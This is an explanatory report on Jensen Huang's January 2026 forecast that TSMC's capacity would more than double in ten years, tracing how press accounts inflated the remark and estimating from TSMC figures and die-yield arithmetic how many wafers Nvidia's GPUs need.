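# Jensen Huang's forecast that Nvidia's demand will double TSMC's capacity

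## What Huang said in Taipei

The American company Nvidia designs the processors that train and run most of the world's large AI systems, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. On 31 January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters outside a restaurant in Taipei that TSMC would probably raise its capacity by much more than 100 percent over the next ten years. According to the fullest account of the evening, he added that Nvidia's own demand would more than double, and he described the expansion as the largest infrastructure build-out of its kind in human history.

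The forecast matters because AI chips come from a small number of very expensive factories, most of them TSMC's, that take years to build. TSMC has to commit the money well before anyone knows whether the orders will come, so it risks idle factories if demand fades and a shortage of AI chips if it builds too little. Within days of the dinner, newspapers and websites had attributed several different forecasts to Huang, some much stronger than others.

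### From wafer to AI chip

A chip starts out as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm (12 inches) across. Over several months, machines print and etch layers of circuitry onto the disc, repeating one pattern across its surface, and a saw then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 45 work, the yield is 75 percent. A manufacturer that improves its yield gets more chips from the same number of wafers, which is one reason the word "capacity" can be ambiguous.

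The factory that does this work is called a fab, and a new one for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars. Each fab runs one or more process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. A newer node fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area. Node names such as "3-nanometre" (N3 in TSMC's catalogue) once referred to a physical dimension but are now only labels.

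TSMC runs many nodes at the same time. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of TSMC's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, puts 3-nanometre chips at 30 percent of wafer revenue, 5-nanometre at 33 percent, 7-nanometre at 11 percent, the new 2-nanometre node at 3 percent and older nodes at the remaining 23 percent. AI accelerators, the AI chips built by companies such as Nvidia, need the leading edge, the newest nodes in volume production.

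To become an accelerator, a finished die has to go through advanced packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of fast memory into a single unit. TSMC's main method for AI chips, CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring. The packaged chips then go into servers. According to TVBS News, Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers include Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, which assemble servers and racks; Delta, which makes the power shelves; Auras and AVC, which make the liquid cooling; and Unimicron, which makes the substrates on which the chips sit. One system of Nvidia's newest generation has nearly two million components and needs 100 to 150 Taiwanese partners.

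### Why Nvidia owns no fabs

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. When Morris Chang founded it in 1987, chip companies normally owned their factories. TSMC offered to make anyone's chips and promised not to sell its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. That made room for companies that only design chips. Nvidia, which Huang co-founded in 1993, was one of them, and as a start-up it could never have paid for a factory. At an earlier new-year lunch for suppliers, which 魏 reported on for the financial site Anue, Huang recalled that he was 33 when he first came to Taiwan to see TSMC, and said that Nvidia could not have happened without it.

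Nvidia could pay for a fab today, but using a foundry still suits it. A fab has to run nearly full to earn back its cost, and a foundry can fill one with orders from phone makers, carmakers and rival chip designers, whose demand doesn't all rise and fall together. The foundry also learns how to raise its yields from all of those orders. In exchange, Nvidia lets TSMC decide how many fabs to build, though it can try to influence that decision by placing orders, paying in advance and arguing for more capacity.

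TSMC gained its near-monopoly slowly, as each node cost more to develop than the last and competitors dropped out or fell behind. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, stopped pursuing leading-edge processes in 2018. Intel's 10-nanometre process was years late. Samsung continued but struggled with yields; Nvidia used it for a generation of gaming processors in 2020, then returned to TSMC. Orders for smartphone chips, especially Apple's, paid for much of TSMC's progress in those years, so when demand for AI rose sharply in 2023, TSMC had both the best process and a working packaging method.

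TSMC now makes AI chips for Nvidia's competitors too, including AMD and Google. Morgan Stanley analysts argued in January 2026 that TSMC would profit whichever of these designs sold best, according to a South China Morning Post story excerpted in the blog post *Nvidia CEO Huang saying Nvidia alone could potentially require TSMC to more* (2026). According to its annual report, TSMC shipped 15 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers (a unit that converts smaller wafers by area) in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 74 percent of its wafer revenue.

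Huang had been asking for more of those wafers for at least two years. In January 2024 he dined in Taipei with Chang and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, to discuss the shortage of AI chips. Lee (2024), in *Nvidia billionaire Jensen Huang dines with TSMC execs in Taiwan*, quoted him calling capacity the greatest single challenge in AI. In November 2025 he attended TSMC's company sports day in Hsinchu. Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang asks TSMC for More Wafers* reports that he told the crowd "No TSMC, no Nvidia" and confirmed to reporters that he had asked for additional supply.

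That request seems to have had some effect. TechNode's *Nvidia CEO visits Taiwan to secure additional AI chip orders* (2025), citing a Chinese trade site, reported that TSMC would raise 3-nanometre output at one site in southern Taiwan from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers a month and reserve more than 35,000 of the added wafers for Nvidia. In the same month, Wei acknowledged the shortage, saying TSMC's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of AI demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'*.

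### The dinner

Huang landed in Taipei on Thursday 29 January 2026 and went first to Morris Chang's home, where they shared whisky and cigars (Chen, Chang and Lei, 2026, *Jensen Huang can’t stop smiling after Morris Chang dinner*). That Saturday he gave a dinner for his suppliers at Juan Yao, a traditional restaurant in the Songshan district where he had hosted them three times before. About two dozen executives came, including Wei, Foxconn's chairman Young Liu and Quanta's chairman Barry Lam (Bruyas, 2026, *Jensen Huang celebrates AI chip production with Taiwan CEOs*), as well as the heads of Asustek, Pegatron, Wistron, MediaTek, Acer and Inventec (Taipei Times, 2026).

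The local press called it the "trillion-dollar dinner", after the combined market value of the guests' companies. (Bruyas gives the trillion in Taiwan dollars, about US$32 billion, which cannot be right, since TSMC alone was worth more than a trillion US dollars.)

Huang spoke to reporters when he arrived at about 5:50 p.m., and came out again several times during the evening to greet fans and hand out food. His remarks probably come from more than one exchange, which may partly explain why outlets quoted different sentences.

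Much of the questioning was unrelated to TSMC. The Wall Street Journal had reported the day before that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was on hold, and reporters asked Huang about it. He called the report nonsense. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026) led with his reply that the investment could be Nvidia's largest ever, and DigitalToday adds that he answered "No" when asked whether it would exceed $100 billion.

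He also said that Grace Blackwell, which pairs Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors with an Nvidia general-purpose processor, had reached full mass production, and that its successor, Vera Rubin, was just entering production. TSMC was making both at once. He complained about the supply of memory chips too.

Huang made the forecast as an aside, standing in the rain between questions about something else. He was laughing when he said that TSMC had to work hard because he needed a lot of wafers, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang Schmoozes, Cajoles Taiwan Suppliers* (2026). Wei posed for pictures beside him and took no questions. The forecast still has some value, because few outsiders can know TSMC's plans better than Huang does. *Jensen Huang wraps up Taiwan visit with TSMC dinner* (Liu and Lei, 2026) reported that he spent nearly three hours the next evening at a private dinner with Wei, TSMC's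 finance chief and two more of its senior executives. But the exact wording of an offhand remark is not strong evidence, and the reports differ on what that wording was.

### The remarks

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Hosts Dinner With Top Tech Leaders in Taipei*, a television report by Hung and Lin for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, includes a clip in which Huang says of the coming ten years that "TSMC will likely increase their capacity by much more than 100%". He calls this "a very substantial scale-up". Reuters quotes the sentence about capacity word for word, so its wording is secure. In that sentence, Huang predicts that TSMC will likely grow, but he doesn't say how much of the growth Nvidia would cause.

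Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) is the best source for the rest of the forecast. *AI demand could more than double TSMC capacity* (Chang, Chiang and Kao, 2026) is the only report that includes the question that prompted Huang's remark about history. Someone asked him how many new fabs TSMC might need, and he gave no number. He replied that the expansion would be unprecedented, the largest infrastructure build-out of its kind in human history, and that Nvidia's demand alone would more than double. Earlier in the story, he is reported as saying that Nvidia alone would need more than twice as many wafers "in the coming years". CNA paraphrases Huang in both places, and neither paraphrase applies the ten-year horizon to Nvidia's demand.

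Huang had already used the phrase about human history at the World Economic Forum in Davos earlier that month. NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, the company's own account of the session, makes clear that he meant AI as a whole, from power plants and chips to data centres, models and applications. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* records that he used it again on CNBC on 6 February, also about AI in general. A listener in Taipei who had just asked about fabs would naturally have heard it as a description of TSMC's fabs. Huang may have meant that, or he may have been using a stock phrase about the whole AI boom. CNA's version adds the words "of its kind", which narrow the claim but don't show which he meant.

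At Davos, Huang had said that TSMC "just announced they're going to build 20 new chip plants", according to a post by AI Gossip (2026). He did not repeat the figure in Taipei, perhaps because TSMC's chief executive was a few steps away.

### How the forecast grew

CNA reported Huang as saying that Nvidia's demand would double, while other reports had him saying that this demand would lead TSMC to double its capacity. The second claim is much larger. If Nvidia took a fifth of TSMC's wafers, for example, doubling its orders would require only a fifth more capacity.

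On 1 February, the South China Morning Post reported the larger claim, also paraphrasing Huang, that Nvidia alone "could require" TSMC to more than double its capacity in the next decade. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim but changed "require" to "force". Williams then combined the Tom's Hardware version with those of Reuters and CNA in *TSMC AI capacity*, written for the trade site eeNews Europe.

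A separate set of reports traces back to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Zuhair's *TSMC Needs to Double Production Over the Next Decade* credits UDN with a direct quotation in which Huang says, after the sentence about 100 percent, that TSMC's capacity "will have to double just to meet NVIDIA's demand". The Chinese technology site IT Home carried nearly the same words, which a post on SemiWiki reproduces in English. TechNode, also drawing on IT Home, reports that Huang specified demand for "advanced process nodes", a detail missing from every report by people who were at the restaurant.

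"Must" comes at the end of this chain, in eTeknix's headline *NVIDIA CEO Says TSMC Must Double Production to Meet Its Own Demand*. The story itself says "will need to", so the headline writer chose "must", but the earlier UDN quotation has "will have to", which means much the same. The South China Morning Post also wrote that TSMC "must" increase output, but in reference to 2026. Huang's joke about this year's wafers may have been mixed into his forecast for the decade.

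The reports probably differ because reporters interpreted one ambiguous sentence in two ways. Something like "just for Nvidia, it will more than double" would yield CNA's version if "it" means demand and UDN's if "it" means capacity. If Huang answered in English, the UDN quotation has also been translated into Chinese and back. This explanation is a guess, and Huang could have meant the stronger reading. He expects AI to remake every industry, so he might well believe that Nvidia will one day need as many wafers as all of TSMC's customers use now. But the evidence for that reading is one paraphrase and one translated quotation, while the weaker reading fits everything that Huang demonstrably said.

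Other retellings presented Huang's forecast as a certainty or as TSMC's own plan. DigitalToday, carrying a story from the Korean agency Yonhap, dropped "likely" and "much" and wrote that TSMC "will increase" its capacity by more than 100 percent. DIGITIMES's *Jensen Huang's First Taiwan Return in 2026* (2026) lists a headline in which Huang "reveals" a "10-year capacity doubling plan", and Zuhair likewise writes that TSMC "plans" the expansion. TSMC had announced no such plan. Two weeks earlier, it had said that its capital expenditure, the money it spends on buildings and equipment, could rise by as much as 37 percent in 2026, to $56 billion, and would keep rising later in the decade. That is compatible with Huang's forecast, but TSMC gave a figure only for 2026.

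### What he left open

Huang's forecast also served Nvidia's interests. Nvidia loses sales when TSMC builds too little capacity, but if TSMC builds too much, Nvidia gets plentiful wafers and a stronger position in price talks, while TSMC pays most of the cost of idle machines. Nvidia will therefore always want TSMC to expect more demand, and telling the press to expect it at a dinner for suppliers is an easy way to encourage that. Nvidia's shareholders also like to hear that growth will last another ten years. Huang still has the same interest as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he returned to in November 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *預告晶片關稅200%！ 川普驚爆：台積電將赴德州建廠* (2026).

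Huang has every reason to talk demand up, but he can still be right, and his record does not look like one of constant exaggeration. In June 2026, after TSMC's annual shareholder meeting, Wei told reporters that AI had developed far faster than TSMC expected, and that even Huang had not seen it coming (洪, 2026, *魏哲家：連黃仁勳也「不知道」AI會快速爆發 台積電加速全力擴產*, Liberty Times).

The forecast is harder to check because Huang did not give a baseline for "more than 100 percent." TSMC's capacity in 2024 was about 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers, according to the company figure that Tom's Hardware cites, almost a third more than the 12.9 million it shipped that year. Both capacity and shipments had grown by the time Huang spoke. He also did not say whether the ten years began with TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 or with the level it would reach during 2026.

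Huang also didn't give a unit. A foundry can measure its capacity in wafers, working dies, transistors or the revenue its fabs could earn. These grow at very different rates because each new node fits more onto a wafer, and the wafer sells for more. Wafers are the natural guess, since he had just been asking for them.

Huang also did not specify a process node. TSMC's total capacity includes older production lines, which make chips for cars and household appliances but not Nvidia's accelerators. Doubling all of it would take more than doubling only the leading edge, where TSMC was already expanding fastest.

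## What doubling TSMC's capacity would mean

TSMC says its fabs had the capacity to make more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. If Huang was counting from that figure, his forecast means well over 34 million a year by about 2035. The extra 17 million would be 1.4 million a month, nearly nine times the 160,000 that a Chinese trade website expected from TSMC's enlarged 3-nanometre site in southern Taiwan.

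Doubling capacity in ten years takes growth of only 7.2 percent a year, since 1.072 to the tenth power is about 2. Huang said "much more than 100%", so his forecast implies a faster rate. Capacity would have to grow by 9.6 percent a year to reach two and a half times its present level, and by 11.6 percent a year to triple.

### What the 17 million wafers include

TSMC makes wafers in three sizes, with nine fabs for 12-inch wafers, six for 8-inch wafers and one for 6-inch wafers. By area, an 8-inch wafer counts as four-ninths of a 12-inch wafer, and a 6-inch wafer counts as a quarter.

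The total also combines technologies that are decades apart. The processes TSMC offered in 2025 range from the new 2-nanometre node to 0.18 micron, or 180 nanometres, which was advanced in the late 1990s. A wafer of power-control chips made on the old process counts as much as a wafer of AI processors, although Nvidia could not make an accelerator on any of the old lines. Those old wafers do have some bearing on AI. In LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the July call, Wei told analysts that power-management chips made on such processes were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them.

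TSMC's total capacity can grow without increasing Nvidia's supply, and vice versa. The fab that TSMC is building in Dresden will make chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres, according to TSMC's *Company Profile*. It will add to the total but produce no AI accelerators. In Taiwan, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, which barely changes the total but lets the company make more of the chips that are scarce. TSMC has also been cutting its 8-inch and 6-inch capacity, as Wei confirmed in January, which slightly lowers the total while the newest nodes expand.

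TSMC doesn't publish the number of wafers it makes on each node, but its revenue gives a rough idea. The 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre nodes brought in 60 percent of its wafer revenue in 2025. If one of those wafers sells for four and a half times as much as the average wafer from the other nodes, which is a reasonable guess, they make up a quarter of all wafers. If output on older nodes stayed flat, leading-edge output would have to grow fivefold for the total to double, or by 17.5 percent a year for ten years. Doubling could therefore be demanding for the fabs that make AI chips, even though it requires only modest annual growth from TSMC as a whole.

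### The past ten years

TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2016), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, puts capacity in 2015 at about 9 million wafers. Capacity nearly doubled over the following decade to 17 million, an increase of 89 percent, or 6.6 percent a year. TSMC could meet the lower end of Huang's forecast by growing slightly faster than that.

These figures are rough. TSMC wrote "over nine million" in its Chinese annual report for 2015 and now writes "over 17 million", so the true growth could be anywhere from about 70 percent to just under 100 percent. Because of rounding, the 2014 capacity given in that report, about 8 million wafers, is lower than the 8.3 million that TSMC shipped that year.

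| Measure | 2015 | 2025 | Growth | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, 12-inch-equivalent wafers | about 9 million | over 17 million | 1.9-fold | 6.6% |
| Wafers shipped | 8.8 million | 15.0 million | 1.7-fold | 5.5% |
| Revenue | $26.6 billion | $122.4 billion | 4.6-fold | 16.5% |
| Revenue per wafer shipped | $3,040 | $8,160 | 2.7-fold | 10.4% |

The shipments and revenue come from TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2015 and TSMC's *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026); the rest is arithmetic.

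Capacity grew unevenly over the decade. TSMC (2016) expected to reach about 10 million wafers in 2016, and was then adding more than a tenth to its capacity each year. Its capacity figure for 2025 is almost the same as the one for 2024, about 17 million, yet shipments rose by 16 percent in 2025. Rounding may hide some new capacity, but TSMC must also have been filling lines that had been partly idle. Its finance chief attributed part of that year's rise in profit margin to fuller use of the fabs. The company shipped nearly nine-tenths of what it could make in 2025, up from about three-quarters in 2024, which leaves much less spare capacity for the next few years.

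Almost all the capacity that TSMC added in those ten years was for new technology. It had three 12-inch fabs in 2015 and has nine now, while it still has six 8-inch fabs and one 6-inch fab. Its most advanced process in 2015 was 16-nanometre. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below, which now account for most of its wafer revenue, had not yet entered production. The next doubling might resemble this near-doubling, with most of the new wafers on nodes that TSMC has yet to introduce.

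Percentage growth understates how much more capacity TSMC would have to add this time. It added about 8 million wafers of yearly capacity between 2015 and 2025, and another doubling would mean adding 17 million, on processes that are harder to run and need more expensive machines. At a steady 7.2 percent a year, the company would add 1.2 million wafers in the first year and 2.3 million in the tenth. The growth will probably come late, since Wei told analysts in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

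### Why revenue grows faster than wafers

Over those ten years, TSMC's revenue more than quadrupled, while its wafer shipments less than doubled. Huang's forecast therefore means something very different if capacity is measured in revenue rather than wafers.

Higher prices account for part of the gap. In LSEG's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst from Arete Research estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen around 20 percent in each of the past two years, and asked whether such increases were now normal. TSMC's finance chief replied that the average keeps rising because every new node costs more than the one before. He added that price gains in recent years had only just covered inflation in tools, materials and labour.

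TSMC's average price per wafer can rise even if it never raises a price, because customers keep moving to newer nodes. For example, a foundry that sells 80 old wafers at $4,000 each and 20 new ones at $18,000 each earns $680,000. If it converts capacity for ten of the old wafers to the new process, it still sells 100 wafers at the same prices, but its revenue rises 21 percent to $820,000. TSMC does roughly this when it converts 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre ones, though the price difference is smaller.

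Packaging accounts for some of the rest, because it adds revenue but no wafers. It brought in about 8 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 (about $7 billion) and slightly over 10 percent in 2025 (more than $12 billion), and the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026. Revenue per wafer rose 17 percent in 2025 with packaging and about 14 percent without it.

Huang's forecast would have been oddly low if he had meant capacity in dollars. In January TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, which would take it from $90 billion to about $275 billion. Revenue in 2029 would then be more than double the 2025 figure, six years before the end of Huang's decade.

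Even this forecast now looks low. Revenue grew by 36 percent in 2025, and in October TSMC expected growth of about 44 percent for 2026, according to a Chinese transcript of the call on the financial site Wallstreetcn (张雅琦, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Two years at those rates would bring revenue to about $176 billion. Growth would then have to slow to about 16 percent a year for revenue to reach only $275 billion in 2029, and no TSMC executive has suggested that it will.

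Counting wafers, by contrast, understates what customers get. TSMC says A14, the node due to enter volume production in 2028, will fit nearly 20 percent more circuitry into the same area than its 2-nanometre node and use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. With several such steps in a decade, 34 million wafers in 2035 would provide far more than twice the computing power of 17 million today. Wafers are still the better unit for forecasting capacity, because new fabs add wafer output.

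### Three readings of the forecast

The press accounts of the dinner contain three different claims about the next ten years. The first is that TSMC's total capacity will double, whoever the customers are. The second is that Nvidia's own orders will double. The third, and boldest, is that Nvidia's orders alone will force TSMC to double its capacity. Simple algebra shows how much these claims differ.

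Suppose that Nvidia uses a share *s* of TSMC's wafers and that its orders grow *g*-fold, while every other customer orders the same as before. Take today's total as 1. Nvidia's part grows from *s* to *sg*, the others stay at 1 − *s*, and the new total is

*sg* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + *s*(*g* − 1).

If Nvidia's orders double, *g* is 2 and the total becomes 1 + *s*. For Nvidia alone to double the total, *s*(*g* − 1) has to equal 1, so *g* = 1 + 1/*s*. Nvidia's orders therefore have to grow by a larger multiple if its current share is smaller.

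| Nvidia's share of wafers now | Rise in TSMC's total if Nvidia's orders double | Growth in Nvidia's orders that would double the total | Yearly rate over ten years | Nvidia's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 21-fold | 35.6% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 11-fold | 27.1% | 55% |
| 20% | 20% | 6-fold | 19.6% | 60% |

The shares are examples because neither company publishes Nvidia's actual share, but they hardly affect the last column. If Nvidia's demand alone doubles TSMC's capacity, Nvidia will take more than half of TSMC's wafers whatever its share is today, because its added orders will equal everything TSMC can make now.

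Other customers are unlikely to stand still, although assuming that they do simplifies the algebra. In January Wei expected growth from smartphones, cars and connected devices as well as from AI, and in July he said that many new companies were entering the AI business. If the others grow *h*-fold, the total becomes *sg* + (1 − *s*)*h*. If Nvidia has a tenth of the wafers and everyone else grows by half over the decade, Nvidia's orders have to grow 6.5-fold, or by about 21 percent a year, for the total to double. Nvidia would then supply a little over half of the growth, so it would not have doubled TSMC alone.

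The remarks that reporters at the restaurant attributed to Huang could all be true if every TSMC customer doubled its orders, which would double the total and leave Nvidia's share unchanged. His forecast therefore doesn't require Nvidia to become a more important customer. But Nvidia's sales had multiplied in three years, so predicting that its orders would only double over ten would be pessimistic, and Huang presumably expected much more.

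### How TSMC's own forecasts compare

TSMC's published growth rates for its newest nodes are far above 7.2 percent. At its April 2026 technology symposium, it forecast that 2-nanometre capacity would grow by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it in two years (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Five fabs were starting 2-nanometre production during 2026, and TSMC expected first-year output to be 45 percent higher than it was for 3-nanometre chips.

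The forecast for the previous nodes is less clear because two sources apply the same growth rate to different capacity. Focus Taiwan reported growth of about 25 percent a year in 3-nanometre capacity between 2022 and 2027. On the July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst cited 25 percent for the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre nodes combined. The analyst's version is more plausible because TSMC had barely begun 3-nanometre production in 2022, and capacity that starts near zero grows much faster than 25 percent a year. The combined figure is also a better guide to leading-edge growth because it excludes the effect of converting one node into the other. At that rate, the combined capacity triples in five years.

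The analyst asked whether the rates still held. Wei seemed surprised that TSMC had shown them in public, then answered, "now is bigger", and declined to say more. In October he expected 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. That is well above 70 percent, but the two-year target may not have gone up, because capacity could double in 2027, grow by 45 percent in 2028 and still average 70 percent growth a year.

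At these rates, a doubling of TSMC's total capacity looks modest. If the leading edge is about a quarter of the wafers, as estimated above, and keeps growing by 25 percent a year while the older nodes stay flat, it will reach five times its present size in a little over seven years. That would double the total within Huang's decade. TSMC would miss the forecast only if its growth slowed sharply or it closed a lot of old capacity.

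TSMC's growth plans for its newest nodes do not support the claim that Nvidia alone will double TSMC's capacity, even though the planned growth is at least as fast as the 20 to 36 percent a year in the table. A new node always grows quickly because it starts from almost nothing, and that growth used to end within a few years. Wei said in October that TSMC had normally stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, and that the new 3-nanometre fabs were an exception. Nvidia's orders would have to keep growing at the rate in the table for ten years, across several nodes.

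AI accelerators provide a closer comparison. TSMC projected in May that demand for accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 82 percent a year, according to The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026). An 11-fold rise is also what Nvidia would need over ten years if it now had a tenth of TSMC's wafers. So growth on this scale has happened once, but for all the companies that design accelerators combined, and from a small base. Nvidia's orders would have to rise from 1.7 million wafers a year, a tenth of TSMC's capacity, to 18.7 million, which is more than all of TSMC's fabs can make today.

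TSMC's revenue forecast for AI accelerators allows a rough test of whether that could happen. In January the company expected this revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it by nine or ten. If revenue per wafer keeps rising by 17 percent a year, as it did across the company in 2025, then revenue growth of 57 percent a year would require about 34 percent more wafers each year. Nvidia's wafer orders would roughly triple between 2025 and 2029, assuming they grow at the same rate as orders for other companies' accelerators. To reach 11 times their 2025 level by 2035, they would have to keep growing by about 23 percent a year for another six years.

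The January rate may be too low, since Wei said in July that AI growth had become "stronger and stronger and stronger" and that TSMC could not settle on a new number. Faster growth at the start would reduce the growth needed after 2029. Even so, the claim that Nvidia's demand alone will double TSMC's capacity is bold, because much of the required growth falls in years for which TSMC has published no forecast. Wei expected demand to stay very strong until about 2029 or 2030, but he was not sure it would avoid a dip before then.

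## How many wafers Nvidia's chips need

Nvidia probably took between 2 and 6.5 percent of the wafers that TSMC shipped in 2025, even though it seems to have accounted for 19 percent of TSMC's revenue. Neither company publishes the wafer count, so outsiders have to estimate it from the size of Nvidia's chips or from TSMC's accounts. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of three.

### From a GPU to wafers

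Nvidia's main AI product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. The machines that print circuits onto a wafer can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, so a single die cannot be larger than 858 mm². Chipmakers call this the reticle limit, after the stencil that carries the pattern. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, had one die of 814 mm². Its successors, Blackwell and Rubin, each join two dies that Nvidia describes as reticle-sized, so 800 mm² per die is a fair round number for an example.

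The usual estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer is

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S),

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, which gives 88 for a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die. Rectangles can't fill a circle, though, so the second term subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge. It divides the wafer's circumference, 942 mm, by the diagonal of a square die, 40 mm, and comes to almost 24. That leaves 64 complete dies. The research group Epoch AI also excludes the outermost 3 mm of the wafer, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components, which would reduce the count to 61.

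Some of those dies will have defects. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. The probability that a die of *A* square centimetres has no defects is then e^(−*AD*). This example assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. Neither company publishes the real figure, but 70 percent is within the 50 to 85 percent that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced nodes. At that yield, a wafer provides about 45 working dies, enough for 22 GPUs, so a million GPUs need roughly 45,000 wafers.

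| Assumed yield | Defects per cm² in the model | Working dies per wafer | Wafers per million two-die GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.087 | 32 | 62,500 |
| 70% | 0.045 | 45 | 44,600 |
| 85% | 0.020 | 54 | 36,800 |

Large dies use wafers less efficiently because a single defect ruins more silicon. At the defect density in the middle row, a 100 mm² phone chip would have a yield of 96 percent, and one wafer would produce about 610 working chips. The GPU die is eight times larger, but a wafer produces nearly 14 times fewer working dies.

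The model underestimates the number of usable dies, because a GPU consists of many identical cores, and Nvidia can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The H100 die has 144 cores, and the standard version uses 132 of them. But a failed packaging step wastes any good dies already attached. If 5 percent of packages failed, a million GPUs would need 47,000 wafers instead of 45,000.

Wafers are a small part of a GPU's cost. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, so the two dies in a Rubin GPU would cost Nvidia around $900 at the assumed yield.

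### The other chips in the rack

Nvidia now sells most of its GPUs as part of larger systems. A Vera Rubin rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera general-purpose processors, about as many switch chips, which let the GPUs exchange data, and network chips that connect the rack to others. Much of this supporting silicon has moved to the 3-nanometre family along with the GPU. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the Vera processor, the switch chips inside and between racks, and the signal processors in the optical links. Nvidia does not design all of these chips. Broadcom makes some of the switches, for example, so TSMC produces those wafers for Broadcom even when the demand comes from a rack of Nvidia GPUs.

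A million Rubin GPUs need half a million Vera processors. If each Vera took as much silicon as one GPU die, the processors would add 11,000 wafers. The switch chips in the racks would add a similar number if they were equally large, bringing the total to about 67,000 wafers per million GPUs. These sizes are also guesses, but they suggest that the supporting chips add significantly to the number of wafers needed.

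SemiAnalysis expected smartphone makers to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and estimated that moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That works out at 156,000 wafers per million GPUs, about three and a half times the figure in the worked example.

Chiam and colleagues don't explain the ratio. They may have counted every 3-nanometre chip in the system and assumed low yields for a design just entering production. Even so, the gap is hard to explain. If the supporting chips needed as much silicon as the GPUs, and only half of all dies worked, a million GPUs would take 125,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's ratio is therefore best treated as a high estimate, and the worked example as a minimum, because it covers only the GPU dies.

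### A year of shipments

The brokerage Wolfe Research expects Nvidia to sell 55,000 Rubin racks and 15,000 racks of the next version, Rubin Ultra, in 2027, according to the investment site I/O Fund. The 55,000 Rubin racks would contain almost 4 million GPUs, and making their dies would take about 177,000 wafers at a yield of 70 percent.

The number of wafers needed for the Rubin Ultra racks is harder to estimate. In 2025 Nvidia described a version with 576 GPU dies in each rack, four times as many as in a Rubin rack. If Nvidia builds them that way, 15,000 Ultra racks would use 193,000 wafers, more than the 55,000 ordinary Rubin racks would use. If each Ultra rack has only as many dies as a Rubin rack, the Ultra racks would use 48,000 wafers. The year's GPU dies would therefore take between 225,000 and 370,000 wafers, or 1 to 2 percent of TSMC's 2025 capacity. At SemiAnalysis's ratio, the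 same racks would take between 0.8 and 1.3 million wafers, or 5 to 8 percent of that capacity.

In November 2025, TweakTown and other sites reported about 35,000 extra 3-nanometre wafers a month for Nvidia, which provides an independent check. That is about 420,000 a year, a little over a fifth of the planned output of the enlarged site in southern Taiwan. At the worked example's ratio, it would cover all the GPU dies in Wolfe's forecast and leave some wafers for other chips, but it is only about half of what SemiAnalysis's ratio requires at the low end. The figure excludes the wafers Nvidia was already getting, and Nvidia has probably asked for more since.

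The most detailed estimate for a past year, by Epoch AI, is that Nvidia's AI chips took 7.4 percent of the world's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, up from 5.4 percent in 2024. Epoch adds the number of AI chips sold to the number in Nvidia's inventory and converts the total into wafers much as above, but with a range of values for each uncertain quantity. It estimates the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer.

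Applying those percentages to Epoch AI's supply figures gives about 283,000 wafers in 2025, up from 135,000 the year before. TSMC made all of them, so Nvidia's AI chips took about 8 percent of TSMC's wafers on those two nodes. Nvidia still made its AI GPUs almost entirely on the 5-nanometre family in 2025, so its share of that family's wafers was about 13 percent. Nvidia's AI chips took 1.9 percent of the 15 million wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped that year.

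Epoch AI's supply figures put TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre nodes at 23 percent of its wafers, which supports the previous section's estimate of about a quarter.

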